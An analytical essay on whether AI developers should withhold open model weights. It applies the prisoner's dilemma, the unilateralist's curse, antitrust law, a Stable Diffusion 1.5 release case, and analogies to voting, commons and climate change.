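A fine of 1 or less has no effect. A fine of 1.5 turns the game into an assurance game, in which each developer does better by withholding only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will withhold too. With a fine above 2, each developer does better by withholding, regardless of what it expects the other to do. Barrett and Dannenberg describe how the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, used trade restrictions against countries that stayed out. If the restrictions cost a country more than it gains by free riding, it will want to join as long as others do.

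A law would need to cover open weights to have this effect. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by two members of the US Congress, would require safety plans and reports on models and incidents. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi had not analysed the bill in detail but doubted that any bill could both prevent catastrophes and let anyone publish whatever open model they like. Critics of the bill fear that a regulator could use it against open models by moving its thresholds. An American fine also does little to deter a developer in Beijing, unless combined with something like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

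### Why the law treats such agreements with suspicion

Rivals could reassure each other most directly by making an agreement, but in the United States that may be illegal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, explains that the Sherman Act forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of some agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, but condemn others, such as price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal *per se*, without looking at their effects. A pact to slow AI development could count as a restriction of output, and if a court decided that it had no other purpose, safety would probably be no defence. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also lists output restrictions among the concerns that cooperation on safety research raises.

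Existing antitrust exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Holland & Knight thinks a court would view companies more favorably if they invested together in safety research but set their own timetables. Each company can offer the reassurance of embedded evaluators without coordinating with its rivals. For measures that do require coordination, Amodei suggests government mediation or an antitrust waiver. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the request as covering talks between rivals about joint limits on the pace of development.

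The suspicion is well founded. A *cartel* is a group of sellers who agree to limit competition so that they can charge more. Its members are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each could gain by undercutting the rest, and competition law tries to keep them in that dilemma to protect their customers. The scores in the tables measure how good each outcome is for the developers. "Both withhold" may be worth 4 to each of them because the public is safer, or because customers who would have downloaded a free model now have to pay for hosted access.

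Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. The American Conservative expects new rules to burden small companies more than established ones. It also questions the evaluators' independence, citing links between one of METR's funders and Anthropic's leadership, and Anthropic's five-year contract to pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion.

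Amodei responds that regulation should cover every leading American company, including those unwilling to cooperate. According to thezvi, he also says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Regulation would meet part of the objection because a public authority would set the limits, but the companies would still influence what that authority believes.

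A pact to withhold weights carries a greater risk of a cartel than a pact to slow down training, because companies that sell hosted access would be agreeing to keep free alternatives to their own products off the market. Suppose, as before, that ten releases would bring the public 60 units of benefit and 100 of harm. A pact that stops them all leaves the public 40 units better off. If the true harm is only 30 units, the same pact leaves the public 30 units worse off, and the companies may profit just as much. The companies also hold much of the evidence about which harm figure is right. A narrower pact could cover only models above a set danger level and leave weaker open models free to compete, but the companies would need to agree on that level.

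## Why is one willing developer enough?

Developers who all put the public first may still disagree about how dangerous a model is. If attackers need only one model, restraint is a weakest-link good, and a single developer that thinks release is safe decides for all the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this developer is likely to be the one that has most overestimated the value of release. They call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*, which arises when each of several people can do something that affects everyone, and each acts if they think it worthwhile.

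"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" uses the spread of rabbits in Australia as an example. In the middle of the nineteenth century there were almost no wild rabbits there, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Everyone else's restraint made no difference once Austin released his rabbits, and nobody could undo the release.

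### The most optimistic estimate decides

No developer in Bostrom and colleagues' model is selfish. Let *V* be the true net benefit to the world of publishing an AI model. No developer knows *V*, so each estimates it with a random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero.

Suppose that *V* is −1, so that release is a mistake, and that developers' errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so that no developer is biased towards release. A developer then publishes only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which has a probability *p* of 15.9%. If *n* developers make independent errors, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 57.8% for five developers and 82.2% for ten. Release happens whenever the highest estimate is above zero. With ten developers, the highest estimate is about +0.5 on average, although the average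 of all ten is usually close to −1.

Auctions have a similar problem, known as the *winner's curse*. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

The curse is mainly a problem for close calls. If the true value is −2, the chance that at least one of ten developers publishes falls to 20.6%, and at −3 it is only 1.3%. But these values are relative to the size of a typical error, so a very harmful release can be a close call if developers' estimates are poor enough.

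The curse also depends on how harms combine. If the harm occurred only after four releases, at least four of the ten developers would have to misjudge the value, which has about a 6% chance. Under the sum rule, one or two of the ten would usually publish by mistake, but each would add only its own model's harm.

AI developers are unlikely to make independent errors, because they use many of the same public tests and read the same research. A flaw in a popular test could mislead them all. The table gives the chance that at least one developer publishes when *V* is −1. In the middle column, half the variance of each developer's error comes from a source they all share.

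| Developers | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% | about 41% | 15.9% |
| 10 | 82.2% | about 54% | 15.9% |

Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse without making any developer's judgement more accurate. If all ten developers rely on the same flawed evidence, they all make the same mistake, and there is no disagreement that might have warned them.

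### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone. Each should hold back enough that, if everyone did the same, the group would act as often as it should. They call this the *principle of conformity*. Developers could follow it by sharing information, discounting their own estimates or deferring to the group.

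Sharing information is the most obvious remedy, because developers who see one another's test results may stop disagreeing. But people often disagree even after seeing the same evidence. Sharing can also be dangerous, because a developer that explains exactly how its model helps attackers gives its rivals information that attackers could use. Talks between competitors about what to release also raise the antitrust problems described earlier.

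A developer can discount its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision makes a difference only if all the others withhold their models, so it should work out what a release is worth on the assumption that its own estimate is the highest. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, write this as

P(*V* | highest) = P(highest | *V*) × P(*V*) / P(highest)

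where "highest" means that the developer's own estimate is the highest. If the value of releases also follows a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy for two developers is to publish only when their estimates are above 0.54. For four developers the cut-off is 1.

With that cut-off, the chance that at least one of four developers publishes a model worth −1 falls from 49.9% to 8.8%. The policy rarely blocks a beneficial release, since at least one developer would still publish a model worth +1 about 94% of the time. It also helps when one of the four ignores it and publishes whenever its estimate is above zero. The chance of a harmful release is then 21.5%, less than half the original figure. But if one developer will publish whatever the evidence shows, the others' caution can't prevent the release.

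*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* concludes that the unilateralist's curse is not an inherent flaw of collective action, because rational agents would take it into account. Bostrom and colleagues agree that ideally rational agents would do this, but doubt that real people can do the calculation. For that calculation, a developer would need to know roughly how many others could publish a similar model and how reliable its own estimates are.

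People can defer to the group without changing their minds. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought". Connor Leahy did something like this in 2019, when he decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2 even though he didn't think the model was especially dangerous.

Almost any rule that gives the decision to one person or to the group removes the bias. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would work, though nobody would accept it. The next table compares several rules for five developers with independent errors.

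| Who decides | A release worth −1 goes ahead | A release worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer alone | 57.8% | over 99.9% |
| One appointed developer | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| A majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| The average of all five estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42.2% |

Voting and averaging do well because independent errors tend to cancel out. If half the error variance is shared, relying on the average of five estimates leads to a harmful release about 10% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the errors are independent.

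A vote also raises the question of who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues suggest including everyone who is able to act, because they are easy to identify, but note that this excludes people who are unable to act only because they thought it was a bad idea and never prepared for it. A vote among companies with an open-weight model ready to publish would leave out those that had decided against making one, as well as the hospitals that attackers might target.

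If developers can't vote on a release, each could publish only if it thinks most of the others would approve. Or developers could defer to existing laws and customs. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where they agreed on guidelines. National laws are less useful for a model that anyone in the world can download, because if every developer obeys its own government, the model's release depends on whichever government is most optimistic about it.

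### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022 shows that one partner in a project can publish a model while another holds back. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) traces Stable Diffusion to research by academics in Munich and Heidelberg, who worked with Patrick Esser of the company Runway. Another company, Stability AI, supplied the computing power. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credited Esser and Robin Rombach, one of the Munich researchers, with leading the work.

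Stability had put off releasing version 1.5. Runway published the weights itself on a Hugging Face page dated 20 October (Hugging Face, *stable-diffusion-v1-5*, 2022). Stability then asked Hugging Face to take the model down. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread started by a member of Hugging Face's staff, julien-c reported that Stability called the release a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face put a warning on the page but left the model up. Runway's chief executive replied in the thread that there had been no breach and thanked Stability for its "compute donation". Stability soon withdrew its request.

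Users in the thread believed that Stability had delayed the model to make sexual images and deepfakes harder to produce, and some blamed pressure from a member of Congress. Stability's next version fits that explanation. In November, Meyer (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology* that version 2.0 made explicit images and pictures of celebrities harder to generate. But The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* predicted that many applications would not switch to version 2.0, despite its better technical quality.

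In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion contained links to images of child sexual abuse. Fortune (2023) reports that the observatory's researcher David Thiel urged legitimate platforms to stop offering an older version of the model for download. Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, 22 months after publishing it. The company called this a "planned deprecation", but ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that a Berkeley researcher had asked Runway about the model only days earlier.

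The withdrawal failed because Runway could delete only its own page, and other users put copies back on the same site. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is an archive copy that one user uploaded after the original disappeared, and Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes another user's copy. The licence, as a user quoted it in the thread, gave everyone a perpetual and irrevocable right to distribute the model. Transformer reported in December 2025 that the model was still circulating widely.

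There is little sign that Runway and Stability were making separate estimates of the same public good, as the curse assumes. Stability's formal complaint was about ownership, Runway's reply was about its mission and its legal rights, and neither discussed abuse. The links in the training data came to light 14 months later, so if both companies had missed them, they shared the error, and shared errors don't produce the curse. The case does resemble the curse in that at least three parties could have published the weights. In the model, three well-meaning parties with independent errors would make a harmful release 40% of the time, compared with 15.9% for one.

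Incentives explain both companies' actions better than an honest disagreement about risk does, although the evidence is circumstantial. Runway and the Munich researchers had quarrelled with Stability over credit. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023), which summarises a Forbes investigation, quotes Björn Ommer, the professor who led the research, as saying that Stability "jumped on this wagon only later on". Stability's founder replied that the company had repeatedly described the model as a collaboration. Publishing the new version under its own name gave Runway some of the recognition that had gone to Stability.

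Values probably mattered too. Many users in the thread welcomed the release because they objected to any censorship of the model, including of artistic nudes, and Runway may have agreed with them. People who hold this view might accept every prediction about misuse and still want the weights published, so more evidence would not settle the disagreement.

Runway's release of Stable Diffusion was probably not redundant. Stanford identified that version, by then an older one and later removed by Runway, as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Runway could also have thought that it was adding little harm, because earlier versions were already available and people had quickly learned to turn off their filters.

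The principle of conformity might not have prevented Runway's release. The principle applies to people who are acting for the common good, so it hardly applies to a company that wants credit. A vote among the three parties might also have favored release, since the university researchers had published the weights of an earlier model themselves in December 2021.

### When conformity does harm

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support a general rule against acting alone. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit that mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed have often brought about progress. One example they give is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among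 them would have kept the papers secret.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. They add that a vote including the public might have supported Ellsberg. Past societies may also have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. This would not justify acting alone in a field that already rewards it, as they suspect modern science does. AI companies also compete to be first, so they are unlikely to be too deferential.

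The objection still has force when one developer knows more than the others. The model assumes that every estimate is equally reliable, but a developer that has tested its AI system for months may have good reason to trust its own judgement over that of nine rivals who haven't seen the results. It should share those results if it can do so safely. If it can't, following the majority may mean withholding a useful system because less informed developers are nervous about it.

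The bias reverses when anyone can *block* a decision. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Suppose ten developers plan a joint release with a true value of +1, and each can veto it. The chance that at least one mistakenly does so is 82.2%, the same as the chance that at least one of ten would publish a model worth −1.

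A rule that let any one of several outside evaluators stop a release would prevent some harmful releases, but also many good ones. A pact that needs every developer's signature has the same bias, because the most pessimistic developer decides. Under the principle of conformity, people with a veto should also give their own estimates less weight, by asking what the decision is worth if everyone else is in favour and their own estimate is the lowest.

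## How far do comparisons with voting and shared resources hold?

Philosophers and economists developed most of the arguments above for voters, shoppers and polluters, not AI developers. The most familiar comparisons, elections and shared pastures, can both mislead where releasing a model works differently.

### What one vote is worth

A single vote changes the result of an election only if the other votes are tied or one short of a tie. For someone who votes for the public's sake, its expected value is the chance of being decisive times the benefit at stake. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, halves that figure, because a coin toss would have given the better candidate half of all tied elections anyway:

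expected benefit of a vote = ½ × *B* × *d*

Here *B* is the total benefit to the public of electing the better candidate, and *d* is the chance that the vote is decisive.

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated *d* for the 2008 US presidential election. They multiplied the chance that a state's electoral votes would be needed for victory by the chance that the vote in that state would then be tied. Both factors are needed because, as *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020) points out, a voter can decide a state without deciding the presidency. The average American had a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive, and a voter in New Mexico or Virginia about 1 in 10 million. If the better president is worth $100 to each of 300 million people, *B* is $30 billion. The average vote is then worth $250 to the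 public and a vote in New Mexico $1,500, far more than voting costs most people.

The philosopher Jason Brennan gives an example in which a vote seems to be worth almost nothing. A candidate is worth $33 billion to the public, and each of 122 million voters has a 50.5% chance of supporting her. The expected value of a vote for her is then a fraction of a dollar with more than 2,600 zeros after the decimal point. Barnett traces this result to the assumption that people vote independently, each with a probability we know exactly. On that assumption, a candidate who is one point behind has practically no chance of winning, which people who follow elections would not believe.

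Barnett's own estimate needs only weak assumptions. Suppose that a million other people vote and the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. Barnett assumes that a favourite who loses has at least an even chance of coming within ten points, as happened in 11 of the 12 upsets he found in US Senate races between 2010 and 2018. The favourite therefore has at least a 5% chance of getting between 45% and 50% of the vote. There are about 50,000 possible totals in that range, and Barnett assumes that an exact tie is at least as likely as any other. The chance of a tie is then at least

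5% × 1/50,000 = 1 in a million

In general, *d* is at least 10*u*/*N*, where *u* is the underdog's chance of winning and *N* is the number of citizens. A larger electorate makes each vote less likely to be decisive, but the result affects more people, so the two effects cancel. If the underdog has at least a 10% chance of winning, voting is worthwhile when electing the better candidate would benefit the average citizen by more than twice the cost of voting. In Brennan's example, a vote is worth at least $135.

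This reasoning doesn't cover every election. Gelman's *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024) discusses a similar lower bound by the philosopher Toby Ord, but he adds in the comments that the chance of a tie in California is far below 1 in 20 million. Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, question the assumption about ties. In one of their examples, 4% of voters vote however a guru tells them to. The favourite will probably get about 52% if the guru stays loyal and 48% if he doesn't, so a result of 50% is less likely than either.

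Developers can make Brennan's mistake too. When each of nine rivals was 90% likely to publish and four releases were needed to cause the harm, the tenth developer's release added only 0.006 units of expected harm. That figure assumes that the rivals decide independently and that the probability is known exactly. If the developer thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the true probability is 30%, the expected harm from its release rises to about 6.7 units, which exceeds the 6 units of benefit, so it should withhold. A market leader whose decisions other developers copy is the counterpart of the guru. The number of releases may then jump past the threshold or stop well short of it, whatever one independent developer does.

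The expected-value argument can be much stronger for a developer than for a voter. In an election, the voters are roughly the same people the result affects, so when the result affects many people, each vote has only a tiny chance of deciding it. Ten developers may make decisions that affect hundreds of millions of people, and each developer could have a one-in-ten chance of deciding the outcome.

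### Where releases differ from votes

Every ballot counts the same, but models differ in capability and reach. Nye and colleagues retell Julia Nefsky's story of a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. Three people want to feed two starving hikers. One has a $10 bill, another a $5 bill and the third a quarter. The two bills buy three bars, and adding the quarter doesn't buy a fourth.

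Suppose the 100 units of harm occur once 400 attackers have a capable model. One famous developer's model would reach 400 attackers by itself, while the models of nine obscure developers would reach ten each. Those nine models would reach at most 90 attackers in total, too few to cross the threshold, and they would add no harm if the famous model had already crossed it. The obscure developers should therefore publish, and the famous one should withhold. If each model counted as one vote, all ten developers would face the same choice.

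Timing also matters. Voters can't respond to one another's ballots because officials keep the count secret until the polls close, but developers can see which models are already out. If the harm takes four releases, and ten developers decide at once without knowing how many others will publish, each expects to add 10 units of harm and should withhold. The world then loses the 18 units of benefit that three harmless releases would have brought. If they decide in turn and know the threshold, the first three can publish safely and the other seven can hold back. But if the fourth publishes by mistake, the remaining six no longer have a reason to withhold.

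Voters know that the candidate with more votes wins, and officials announce the winner, but developers have no such rule for how many releases are too many. Suppose five models have been released without a disaster. If everyone knows that the threshold is nine, a sixth developer can publish without adding any harm. If the threshold was originally equally likely to be any number from one to ten, the five safe releases rule out one to five and leave six to ten equally likely. The sixth release then has a 1 in 5 chance of causing the disaster, or 20 units of expected harm, and the developer should withhold the model.

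The most important difference is that no voter can elect a president alone. When attackers need only one model, releasing it is more like voting on a committee where any one member can pass a motion. The table shows what happens when ten developers decide at once and each of a given developer's nine rivals independently publishes with the stated probability.

| Chance that each rival publishes | Expected harm of the tenth developer's release if the threshold is four | If one release is enough |
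|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 16.4 | 0.2 |

With 6 units of benefit at stake, the developer should publish at 10% and withhold at 50% if the harm takes four releases. If one release is enough, it should withhold at 10% and publish at 50%. A developer that thinks of its release as a vote may therefore do the opposite of what it should.

### Hardin's pasture

The best-known argument about shared resources comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's *Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). The essay is mainly about population growth, but it uses the example of a pasture open to everyone, which Hardin took from an 1833 pamphlet. A herdsman who adds one more animal gets nearly all of its value, which Hardin counts as +1, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, which he counts as −1. With ten herdsmen, each bears 0.1 of the damage, so the one who adds the animal comes out 0.9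 ahead. They all reason this way and keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

Hardin observes that pollution is the tragedy of the commons in reverse, since people put something harmful into a shared environment instead of taking something out. He thinks private property can protect a pasture, but preventing pollution takes laws or taxes because nobody can fence off the air. Publishing a dangerous model is closer to pollution than to overgrazing, and the internet is also hard to fence off.

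He also argues that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system at the time. A plainsman 150 years earlier could kill a bison for its tongue and discard the rest without being wasteful in any important sense, but doing so with only a few thousand bison left would appall people. The morality of releasing a model also depends on the state of the system, but sometimes in the opposite direction. Under the maximum rule, publishing a model matters less after others have published equivalent ones, whereas killing a bison matters more after others have killed many.

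### What Ostrom found

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won a Nobel prize in economics in 2009, showed that people often share resources without the ruin Hardin predicted. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, users have often managed common property with rules that developed over long periods and that outsiders underestimated. Rules work better when users help make and enforce them, and users monitor one another better than outsiders do. Psych Safety's *Beyond Markets and States*, a short summary of her work, mentions irrigation systems in Nepal and forests in a dozen countries. Ostrom didn't think cooperation was guaranteed. "There are settings in which they will grab like mad," she said of resource users in an interview quoted in Mongabay's *Can Elinor Ostrom’s revolutionary ideas halt climate change, improve people’s livelihoods* (2014).

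Elinor Ostrom identified several conditions that lasting arrangements for managing shared resources tend to have in common. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists clear boundaries, a fair relation between what users take and what they contribute, rules that most of the people affected can help change, and monitoring. Psych Safety adds graduated sanctions, inexpensive ways to settle disputes, and recognition by the government.

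**Clear membership.** An irrigation group knows which farmers may draw water and can cut off anyone else. Only a few companies can now train a leading model from scratch, so a list of the most important developers would be short. But those developers couldn't stop an outsider from publishing a model, and under the maximum rule one outsider is enough. The list would also be far too short for harms such as deepfakes, since thousands of people upload their own variants of image models.

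Developers are well placed to monitor one another because they have the skills and computing power to test rivals' models, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss. On a shared pasture, a herdsman who spots a neighbour's extra cow can have it removed before it does much damage. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so monitoring has to start before release.

Graduated sanctions impose a mild penalty for a first offence and heavier ones for repeated offences. Suppose a developer gains 5 units from each release, and the penalties are a warning the first time, 3 units the second and 9 the third. The developer will publish twice and then stop. If each model causes a separate 10 units of harm, the developer causes 20 units before it stops. If attackers need only one model, the developer's first release causes all 100 units of harm before it receives the warning.

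A village can adapt its rules to a dry year, and developers could similarly set different rules for biology and hacking. But they would need permission to discuss restraint with one another, and American competition law gives them little of the right to make their own rules that Ostrom thought users needed. The rules would also affect the universities, hospitals and small companies that rely on open-weight models. Ostrom's principle implies that these users should help change the rules, but that would be hard to arrange because they are scattered around the world.

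### What the pasture gets wrong

Grass that one cow eats is gone for the others, so each herdsman has a selfish reason to want the others to hold back. A model is not used up when people download it. Security staff's time is a better candidate for a scarce shared resource, since a team dealing with one attack can't deal with another. If developers publish ten models in a month, they may exhaust that capacity, and spacing out the releases could let the teams catch up.

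A pasture also grows back if the herdsmen act soon enough. Suppose it can feed 100 cattle and there are 110. The herdsmen can keep 90 for a few years until the grass recovers, and then set a better limit. But if open-weight models have reached 70 on the capability scale and the danger level turns out to be 60, stopping all further releases leaves them at 70. Ostrom's communities could develop good rules slowly because most of their mistakes were reversible, but developers may not get a chance to correct theirs.

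Overgrazing ruins the herdsmen, whereas most of the harm from a dangerous model falls on people who had no part in releasing it. Suppose that ten developers each gain 5 units from publishing a model and each cause 10 units of harm, and that together they bear a tenth of the total harm. If all ten publish, they gain 50 units and lose 10, which leaves them 40 units better off as a group, while outsiders lose 90. Even if the developers governed themselves perfectly, they would agree to publish all ten models. Ostrom's conditions help a group stop its members from harming one another, but they don't give the group a reason to protect outsiders.

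The comparison with a shared pasture still fits one part of the problem well. A developer gains customers and prestige from a release, while any harm is spread over so many people that few have much reason to object. Ostrom's emphasis on monitoring also applies, even where sanctions would come too late. Mongabay reports that in her Nobel lecture she said resources in good condition have users with a long-term interest who invest in monitoring and building trust. Monitoring matters in the same way to developers who would hold back if others did, because they need evidence of what the others are doing.

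### Is it more like climate change?

A comparison with climate change avoids two of these problems, since emitters add something to a shared environment and much of the harm falls on other people. Warming depends roughly on total carbon dioxide emissions over time, so the comparison suits harms that add up, such as sexual images of different women.

Climate change is a poor guide to harms that depend on the best open-weight model. If countries responsible for 80% of emissions stopped emitting, they would prevent most of the further warming even if the rest carried on. A climate treaty can therefore do a lot of good without covering everyone, whereas a pact to withhold models does nothing to reduce these harms if one equally capable developer stays out and publishes. The comparison may also make developers too pessimistic. Nobody can stop global warming alone, whereas a developer whose model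 is well ahead of every other could prevent the harm, at least for a while, by not publishing it.

The climate debate clarifies what it means to bring a harm forward. Some argue that if one car trip crosses an emissions threshold, another would soon have crossed it anyway. The philosopher John Broome replies that the atmosphere is so unstable that even a tiny change in timing could affect where a storm strikes. Nefsky answers that such a change is as likely to prevent harm as to cause it, so the chances cancel out. Similarly, releasing a tenth equivalent model might change which hospital a gang attacks, but that gives no reason to expect more attacks.

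Nefsky thinks another reply works better. Global emissions may one day peak and then fall. If they peak just as they cross a threshold, no later trip would have crossed it anyway, so each trip made a difference. She considers this coincidence very unlikely, but something similar is easier to imagine with open-weight models. If governments are about to ban the release of weights above a certain capability, a developer that publishes just before the ban may set the level of open capability for years, because the rival that would have matched it the next month no longer can. With only a few developers, a release has a real chance of being the last one before such a ban.

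The table sets the comparisons beside two kinds of harm from open-weight models.

| Case | Number of actors | How contributions combine | Can people reverse the result? | Can others see who defects? | Who bears the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | Over 100 million voters | Known threshold, state by state | Partly, at the next election | No, ballots are secret | Mostly the voters and their fellow citizens |
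| Shared pasture | Usually one community | Sum, until the grass fails | Often, if they cut their herds in time | Yes, neighbours can count cattle | Mostly the herdsmen |
| Climate change | Billions of people, about 200 countries | Roughly a sum, with possible thresholds | Only very slowly | Partly, from fuel records and measurements | Everyone, including future generations |
| Open-weight models: harms that add up | A few developers and thousands of people who modify their models | Sum | No, copies remain | Yes for public releases, no for privately shared variants | Mostly outsiders |
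| Open-weight models: harms set by the best model | A few leading developers | Maximum | No, though defences may improve | Yes, but only after release | Mostly outsiders |

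## When does a single developer have a duty to withhold?

A developer should withhold a model if publishing it would probably do more harm than good. But ten developers can each find that their own release passes this test and still cause 100 units of harm together. Some philosophers have therefore looked for duties that don't depend on how much harm a single act adds.

### Taking part in a joint project

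Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. More than a thousand aircraft took part, and many crews dropped their bombs on a city that was already burning, so hardly any single crew changed the number of deaths. Kutz still holds each airman accountable for the destruction, because each intentionally did his part in a shared operation. On this view, people are accountable for what their group does even if their own contribution made no difference.

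The principle explains why two gunmen who plan a killing together are both guilty. It could also apply to the companies and academics who built Stable Diffusion together. It doesn't fit ten rival developers, because they aren't working together. They don't share the attackers' aims either. A developer would be joining in the attacks if it removed a model's refusals and offered the model on a hackers' forum, but not if it published a model to win customers, even if it could predict that some users would be criminals.

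Kutz recognises that people can also do harm together without a common aim, as drivers do when they pollute the air. He holds them accountable on weaker grounds, including what their conduct reveals about their attitude to the victims. A developer shows indifference if it publishes without checking for danger, but not if it checks carefully and finds that its release adds none.

### Fair shares of restraint

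A developer may have a duty to withhold a model out of fairness to developers who have withheld theirs. If nine developers give up sales to keep the internet safer, a tenth that publishes its model takes advantage of them. Similarly, a passenger who skips the fare on a half-empty train costs the railway nothing, but she treats the other passengers unfairly because they paid for a service that she enjoys for free.

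When attackers need only one model and nine of the ten developers withhold, the tenth's release causes all 100 units of harm. That is reason enough to withhold, so fairness adds little. Fairness matters more when the harm requires four releases, because three developers can then publish safely. All ten have an equal claim to those three places, and a developer that takes one unilaterally leaves the others to withhold. Drawing lots would be fairer, and choosing the three most useful models would be better for the public.

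Fairness gives a developer a duty not to exploit other developers' restraint, but that duty disappears if nobody else is holding back. Fairness among developers also doesn't protect outsiders. If ten developers all publish, they treat each other fairly, but hospitals still bear the harm.

### Duties that change with other people's behaviour

Contractualists think an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. In *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, Kahn (2023) assesses such principles by how they would work if many people ignored them, rather than by assuming that everybody will follow them. An acceptable principle has to protect the victims at realistic levels of compliance, keep each person's burden reasonable and share the burdens fairly.

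She writes about harm that results from many uncoordinated acts and is worse than the sum of the wrongful harms attributable to each act. Her examples include climate change and gentrification. She argues that people have a duty to *collectivize*, which means working towards an authority that can prevent such harm reliably and fairly. If serious harm is likely before any such authority exists, they must also refrain from the kind of act that causes it, provided their restraint could help. Here she builds on Nefsky's account of helping without making a difference. She prefers it to Parfit's approach because she expects it to protect people better when many don't comply. Other considerations can outweigh either duty.

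As on Nefsky's account, a developer's duty to withhold ends once others have published enough models to cause the harm. The developer still has a duty to seek an authority, because developers will soon face the same choice with the next generation of models.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks individuals have a duty to press for collective rules but need not hold back themselves. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), he imagines driving a car with terrible fuel economy on a sunny Sunday, just for fun. He tests a series of moral principles and finds none that shows the drive is wrong, since global warming will be just as bad if he stays at home. He concludes that he should try to get the government to act.

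A single citizen's letter to a politician may make as little difference as a single drive. AI companies can't use this excuse for not lobbying, since there are few of them and governments listen to them. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument also excuses the Sunday driver only because the drive does no harm, and a developer that publishes the first dangerous model can't claim that. Laws may also take years to pass, too late to stop the next release.

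### What one choice reveals about another

Developers might also have a reason to withhold because they think alike. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made this argument in *Scientific American* in 1983. Suppose developers A and B are in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where each scores 4 if both withhold and 2 if both release, while a lone releaser scores 5 and a lone withholder 0. If they have the same information and are equally rational, they will reach the same conclusion, so they will either both withhold or both release. Since 4 is better than 2, both should withhold. Hofstadter called this way of thinking *superrationality*.

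The argument still works if the two are only likely to agree. Let *r* be the chance that B makes the same choice as A, whichever choice that is. A's average scores are then

withholding: 4*r* + 0 × (1 − *r*) = 4*r*

releasing: 2*r* + 5 × (1 − *r*) = 5 − 3*r*

Withholding is better when *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

*Causal decision theorists* reject this calculation. They think people should choose acts for their effects, and if A and B decide separately, A's choice has no effect on B's. A therefore does better by releasing, whatever B does. A's choice may be evidence about B's, but it can be pointless to act for the sake of good evidence. Suppose smoking were harmless, and a gene caused both lung cancer and a desire to smoke. Smokers would get cancer more often than other people, but quitting wouldn't lower their risk, because they would still have the gene.

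*Evidential decision theorists* think people should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. They reply that two developers who reason in Hofstadter's way score 4 each, while two causal theorists score 2 each. Causal theorists answer that either developer could have scored 5 by releasing, since the other withheld. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

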